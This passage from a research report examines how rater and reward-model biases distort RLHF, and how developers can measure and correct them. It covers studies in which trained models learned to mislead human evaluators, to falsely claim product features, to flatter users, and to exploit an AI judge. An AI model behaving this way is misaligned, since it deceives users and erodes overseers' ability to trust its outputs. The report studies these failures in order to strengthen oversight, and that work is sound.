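OpenAI's account is good evidence that customers' ratings can favour agreement, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. It says only that user feedback "can sometimes" favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift. To measure how much the thumbs-based reward contributed, OpenAI would have had to train several versions of the model, each leaving out one change, and it reports no such comparison. The expert testers' judgements are also an imperfect standard, because the testers were model designers rather than psychologists, and some were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy.

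OpenAI judged the A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the tests shared the new reward's bias, which helps explain their good result.

### Models that learn to convince their raters

Training can also make a model's mistakes harder for raters to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write Python programs. They used two reward models for the story questions, one fitted to Arena votes and the other to people's verdicts on similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests.

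People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
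| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

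The result is historical evidence, and weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the result and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the stories. Because the trained model could not learn to answer correctly, it learned to sound convincing instead. In their rerun, it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

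Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Arena-vote experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or the other two set-ups. In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers reply that they hid the story deliberately, since people short of time can't check long documents either. That is a fair description of many hired raters. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that training can teach persuasion when whoever supplies the reward cannot check the facts.

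*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8b claimed much more often that products had the features customers wanted after it was trained for user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature, it claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it still made the claim in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. Its internal estimates of the truth changed much less than its claims did. By contrast, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that a model trained to persuade produced more obvious fabrications and became worse at recognising them.

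The most recent test with a capable model used an AI judge instead of people. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. The same model reached 77.3% when trained on correct answers.

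### Remedies and what they require

| Remedy | What the developer must know in advance | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a feature's effect from the reward | The feature, and how much of its effect is bias | The model exploits a different feature |
| Train on counterexamples | The feature, and how to vary it alone | Overcorrection |
| Mix in expert labels | Which kinds of item the raters get wrong | Too few labels to outweigh the others |
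| Use criteria written by experts | What a good response should and should not do | Faults that the criteria omit |
| Limit the optimisation | Nothing about the feature, but enough true labels to decide when to stop | Losing real improvement |

**Removing a feature.** Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared a reward model's internal activity on long and short versions of correct answers, and removed the difference before the model calculated its score. Across five reward models, this method reduced biases related to length, position and expressions of uncertainty with little loss of general accuracy, but it did not work well for sycophancy. The developers of several newer reward models had tried to remove the preference for long answers and overcorrected, so these models penalised length even in correct answers.

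Correcting one bias can create other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the fall in accuracy. The penalty probably had these effects because hedging takes words and reward models tend to favour confidence.

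The right strength for a correction is also hard to guess. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a reward that favoured short responses. Without correction, the model's responses became 35.2% shorter, and with the full correction they became 33.6% longer.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, here meaning agreement with users' false beliefs. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. They did not test the penalty, and they warn that a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

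**Counterexamples.** In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing response in existing pairs to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then trained reward models to keep preferring the winner. The models' average disagreement with the majority of human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the original models had not favoured these more than people did. Developers should therefore measure each bias before correcting it. The human raters were crowdworkers, and the researchers did not train a language model with the corrected reward models.

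Most such methods target a single known bias, according to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025). Averaging several reward models doesn't require knowing the bias in advance, but it doesn't remove errors the models share. Panels of AI judges have the same limitation.

Simply adding expert labels to the training data does little to correct a bias. If hired raters choose the longer response 60% of the time and experts 50%, a mixture with one expert label in ten still favours it 59% of the time. The developer can instead give the expert labels more weight, or tell the model which kind of rater judged each example. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labelled training examples by how strict their evaluator was, then asked the model for responses that would satisfy a strict evaluator. Agreement with false claims fell from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, but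 the method failed in three of nine runs.

The evidence for **expert criteria** is indirect and mixed. A detailed rubric worked well for judging emotional support, but experts' stated criteria mostly did not help a model score business proposals. The proofs by Lamparth and colleagues also cover rewards based on criteria, so a model can still exploit whatever the criteria leave out.

**Limiting the optimisation.** In the best-of-*n* example, stopping at four responses keeps the share of long ones at 59%, but average quality is 0.80 instead of 0.97. Developers who use reinforcement learning can penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, or stop training early. Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody can find the best stopping point without true labels.

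As an alternative, they trained the model to criticise its own solutions as well, so that the judge saw an argument against each one. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers, and stayed near the peak for much longer. The method worked only with a word limit on the criticism. In early trials without one, the critic won nearly every time by writing at length, which exploited the judge's bias towards long text.

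### Fresh expert labels at each stage

A bias measured before training may not apply afterwards. If training on the judge's verdicts increases the share of comparisons in which Model A's response is longer from 60% to 90%, the judge's bias grows from nine points to about 17. Subtracting the original nine points would leave about eight points of false improvement.

Tests on old responses cannot settle whether a remedy worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful fix, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on a fixed set of responses, even when the true quality of each one is known. None of the 30 published works on remedies that they reviewed reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. The developer has to examine what the trained model writes:

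1. Set aside prompts that play no part in training. Before training, have experts and the usual raters compare responses from the starting model and a fixed rival.

2. Try the reward with best-of-*n* first. This is cheaper than a full training run and often reveals which features the reward favours. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the check with at least two different starting models.

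3. At each stage of training, collect new responses to a random sample of the reserved prompts. Experts rate them against the rival's without seeing the reward scores or knowing which model wrote what.

4. Record the experts' win rate, the disagreement rate and the net bias. Also track length, stated confidence and agreement with the user, including any that the remedy did not target.

5. Ask experts to note anything that seems wrong, even if no criterion covers it. At OpenAI, such impressions were the only warning.

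6. Decide beforehand what will stop the training, such as a reward that rises while the experts' win rate falls. Go back to the last version that passed.

7. Keep these labels out of training. If the developer uses them to adjust the reward, the next check needs new ones.

Detecting a nine-point bias took 283 items and about $4,500 at the price given earlier, so checking at five stages would cost about $23,000. A developer with less to spend could check fewer stages, but should always check the version it intends to release.

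## Estimating bias when expert labels are missing or unreliable

Experts may cost too much, disagree on most items, or know less than the model they have to rate. A developer then has to compare the raters with something other than expert labels, and every substitute requires assumptions. The methods below are ordered from the weakest assumptions to the strongest.

### Items with a known answer

A developer can create a pair in which the better response is known by planting an error, such as a wrong drug dose, in a copy of a sound response. Raters then choose between the two. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a model write two long factual answers to each prompt and put errors into one of them. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie and picked the sound answer in 77% of the rest.

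Planted errors can also show the direction of a bias. Suppose a developer plants an error in the shorter response in 100 pairs and in the longer response in another 100. Raters pick the response without the error in 90 of the pairs where it is longer, but in only 60 of the pairs where it is shorter. They therefore choose the longer response in 90 + 40 = 130 of the 200 pairs, or 65%. The correct share is 50%, so their net bias towards length is 15 percentage points.

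Tests can show whether a computer program is correct without an expert label. Findeis and colleagues paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with GPT-4 programs that failed the tests. AI judges without tools picked the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing. The cause is uncertain. GPT-4 wrote all the wrong programs and none of the right ones, so the judges may have preferred its style. Pairing right and wrong programs by the same model would avoid this problem.

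In other cases, customers can report later how the advice worked out. The developer sees only the outcome of the response each customer received, so it has to assign customers to models at random and follow up with all of them. Outcomes also depend on things other than the response, such as what the sister does in the birthday example. If the advice helps 57% of Model A's customers and 60% of Model B's, the developer needs about 4,200 customers per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It may have replaced both models by the time it has collected those outcomes.

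Results on items with known answers may not carry over to open-ended work. A planted error is usually one false statement in an otherwise good response, while poor judgement can affect the whole response. The developer also plants only the kinds of error it has thought of. A rater who notices the added sentence "your sister is selfish" may still not notice when a response takes the woman's side through its tone. Planted errors therefore work best as a minimum standard, since raters who miss obvious errors are unlikely to catch subtle ones.

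### Inferring the truth from several raters

If several raters have judged the same items, a statistical model can estimate the right answers and each rater's accuracy together. Dawid and Skene developed the best-known method in 1979 to recover patients' true answers from recorded ones, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Their method gives more weight to raters whose answers fit well with everyone else's.

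Suppose three raters compare 1,000 pairs of responses from two models. They all agree on 450 pairs, rater 1 disagrees with the other two on 130, rater 2 on 210 and rater 3 on 210. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that each model gives the better response in half the pairs and that each rater's accuracy doesn't depend on which model's response is better.

1. Treat the majority's choice as the truth for now. Rater 1 is in the majority on 870 pairs and so appears to be 87% accurate. Raters 2 and 3 appear to be 79% accurate.

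2. Use these accuracies to work out how likely each answer is. When rater 1 disagrees with the others, either rater 1 is right and they are both wrong (0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038), or the reverse (0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081). Rater 1's chance of being right is 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.081), or 32%.

3. Recalculate each rater's accuracy with these probabilities in place of the majority's choices. Rater 1 is now at 85% and the others are at 74%.

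4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing, which here takes several dozen rounds. They settle at 90% for rater 1 and 70% for the others. When rater 1 disagrees with the other two, rater 1 is now right with a probability of 62%, so the algorithm overrules the majority.

If the raters' errors are independent, these estimates are correct, and 90% of the final labels are right, compared with 87% for a majority vote. The full method estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity, along with A's true win rate, which together give each rater's net bias.

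The same votes would fit equally well if every label were reversed and every rater were usually wrong. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) therefore starts each rater at a random accuracy between 50% and 100%, which steers it towards the solution where raters are better than chance.

The method fails when raters share errors. Suppose raters 2 and 3 are AI judges trained on similar data. Each is still right on 70% of pairs, but both are wrong on the same 25%, whereas independent errors would overlap on 9%. Rater 1 is a person who is still right on 90% of pairs and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. All three now agree on 610 pairs, rater 1 disagrees with the others on 290, and each AI judge disagrees with the others on 50. The algorithm estimates an accuracy of 95% for each AI judge and 68% for rater 1. Only 74% of its labels are right, so the developer would do better to use rater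 1's answers alone.

This problem cannot be detected from the votes. Three raters choosing between A and B can produce eight combinations of answers. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so only seven can vary independently. The full model also has seven unknowns, which are three sensitivities, three specificities and A's win rate. It can therefore fit the votes perfectly even when its accuracy estimates are wrong. If all three raters like long responses, the estimated truth will favour long responses too. In Kohli's tests of AI judges, Dawid–Skene was among the methods that recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

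Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests without a perfect reference test. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes models with extra terms for errors that tests share. Three raters don't provide enough data to estimate these terms. Four raters provide 15 free shares for nine basic unknowns, which leaves room for some of the extra terms. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. Allowing for dependence reduced precision only slightly.

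Judges from different companies still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's models.

Some conclusions about judges' accuracy don't require assuming that their errors are independent. If two judges choose opposite winners on 40% of pairs, one of them must be wrong each time, so they can't both be right on more than 80%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this logic by finding every set of accuracies consistent with the judges' answers, allowing for shared errors. This check can show that at least one judge falls below a standard, but not that any judge meets it, because two judges that always agree could both be wrong.

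### Other models as the reference

A developer can also treat other models' verdicts as the truth. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared human labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, with the scores of eight highly ranked reward models. The table gives the share of human labels by how many of the models agreed with them:

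| Reward models that agreed | Pairs about harmlessness | Pairs about helpfulness | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 22.3% | 42.4% | 37.1% |

Most of the models therefore disagreed with about a quarter of the human labels. Three new annotators then rechecked 160 pairs, 40 from each row, and could also say that both responses were good or both were bad. The more reward models had agreed with a label, the more often the annotators agreed with it too. Among the labels that every model and most of the annotators rejected, the researchers attributed 64% to plain human mistakes. In many of the harmlessness pairs, both responses were bad, so the original raters had to make a meaningless choice.

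The recheck supports using a committee of reward models to find labels worth checking again, but not to measure bias, because reward models learn from preference ratings and may share the raters' biases. Suppose the hired raters like long, warm responses and prefer Model A in 57% of comparisons, and a committee trained on their ratings also scores A higher in 57%. Measured against the committee, the hired raters appear to have no net bias, while the psychologists, who prefer A in 48%, appear biased against A by nine points.

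Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may differ from true human preferences. They reversed the labels that no reward model agreed with, removed some others and trained a model on the resulting data. GPT-4o rated that model's responses at least as good as those of a model trained on the original labels in 77 of 100 comparisons. This test has the same circularity because it also relies on a model's judgement, and human raters would have been a more independent check.

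### Estimating human bias from a model's bias

A model that copies its raters' biases can be useful if a few expert labels exist. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, propose a method for cases where the experts and the people under study have judged different items. They define bias as a difference in error rates between groups, such as men and women. A developer could adapt it to long and short responses:

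1. Train one model per rater to predict that rater's decisions, for example whether the rater would approve a response.

2. Adjust each model's cut-off for approval separately for long and short responses, so that the ratio of predicted to actual approvals is the same for every rater and both groups. This is meant to remove bias that the training introduced.

3. Have each model predict its rater's decisions on the responses that experts have labelled.

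4. Compare the predictions with the expert labels. If a rater's model approves 85% of the good long responses and 65% of the good short ones, the estimated bias towards length is 20 points.

Dong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method ranks raters correctly by bias. The raters' items and the experts' items must come from the same population. The model must also have the right mathematical form, so that its prediction adds no information about the truth once we know the rater's decision. This requirement on the model is strong for free text. If a rater approves wrong answers from one field and the model can't recognise that field, its predictions will miss the bias.

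The method suits old ratings by people who have since left. If the raters are still available, it is simpler and safer to have them rate the items that experts have labelled.

### Search and code tools for AI judges

Instead of replacing the experts, a developer can help cheaper raters to check more. Findeis and colleagues gave AI judges a web search for facts and a program that runs code. The table shows how often the judges chose the right response without and with these tools:

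| Kind of response | Judge with a simpler set-up | GPT-4o with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 63% → 81% (GPT-4o) | 78% → 80% |
| Competition programs | 31% → 71% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 38% → 72% |
| Hard maths problems | About 56% with tools | Better without tools |

For long factual answers, better instructions alone produced most of the improvement that the tools did. The tools' large gain was on programs, where running the code reveals errors that are hard to see by reading. On easy programming tasks, where the leading judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. In nine of 30 sampled failures, the system had chosen the wrong tool. These judges are now old, so the pattern across subjects is more useful than the percentages.

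### AI help for human raters

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested several kinds of AI help for crowdworkers judging whether sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. The researchers compared the crowdworkers' verdicts with careful human labels. On all 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of unassisted crowdworkers was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the crowdworkers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

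The next table shows individual crowdworkers' accuracy on those 280 sentences:

| What the crowdworkers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped crowdworkers when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. Seeing the evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Seeing two opposing AI arguments had little effect either way.

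Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when the researchers used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and, for the other sentences, the majority vote of crowdworkers who had seen the evidence. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so this figure may be slightly too high. By a later round, practice had made unassisted crowdworkers more accurate, and showing crowdworkers the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

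In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed lay people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations. On questions where the model was unsure, this raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The researchers call this overreliance, but the suggestions did not lower average accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, even though they did not reliably help people find its errors.

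Dividing questions into smaller tasks raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts. It did not improve deception detection, because the model split up the topic of the conversation without checking whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no advantage overall.

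These results suggest that preference raters should see sources and test results before any AI verdict. The developer should also check the raters' accuracy separately on items that the AI gets wrong, as with experts who use AI.

### Tests with experts held back

Researchers test whether assistance can replace expertise using sandwiching, so called because the model's ability lies between the non-expert's and the expert's. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a setup in which a non-expert supervises a strong model with the help of some method, and an expert who takes no part in the supervision evaluates the result. The closer the result comes to what expert supervision would achieve, the better the method.

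Suppose hired raters match psychologists' labels on 70% of pairs, an AI judge alone on 80%, raters with AI help on 83%, and a second psychologist on 88%. AI help closes 13 of the 18 points between hired raters and experts, but the AI judge alone closes 10, so the raters add only three. The developer should also compare the net bias, which can grow even as agreement improves.

A 2022 sandwiching experiment found that people who could talk to a language model did better than both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that, on the factual questions, people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. People who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were right less often, although harder questions may have led to longer conversations. If people's own knowledge explains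 the gain, the gain will shrink as models learn what those people know.

Sandwiching also stops working when no expert can reliably check the model. One response is to divide the work among specialists who can each rule out some answers without knowing the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from these partial labels. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, each with equal probability. When the model is wrong, it will have picked the ruled-out answer a third of the time, so if it picks that answer on 10% of all questions, it is wrong on about 30%. With 400 questions, the 95% interval is about ±9 points, twice as wide as with full labels, so the paper also combines partial labels with full ones.

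The developer can run sandwiching tests on increasingly difficult questions that experts can still check, using successively stronger models. If assisted raters' advantage over the AI alone shrinks towards zero as the questions get harder and the models get stronger, there is little reason to expect the raters to catch the model's errors on questions that experts cannot check.
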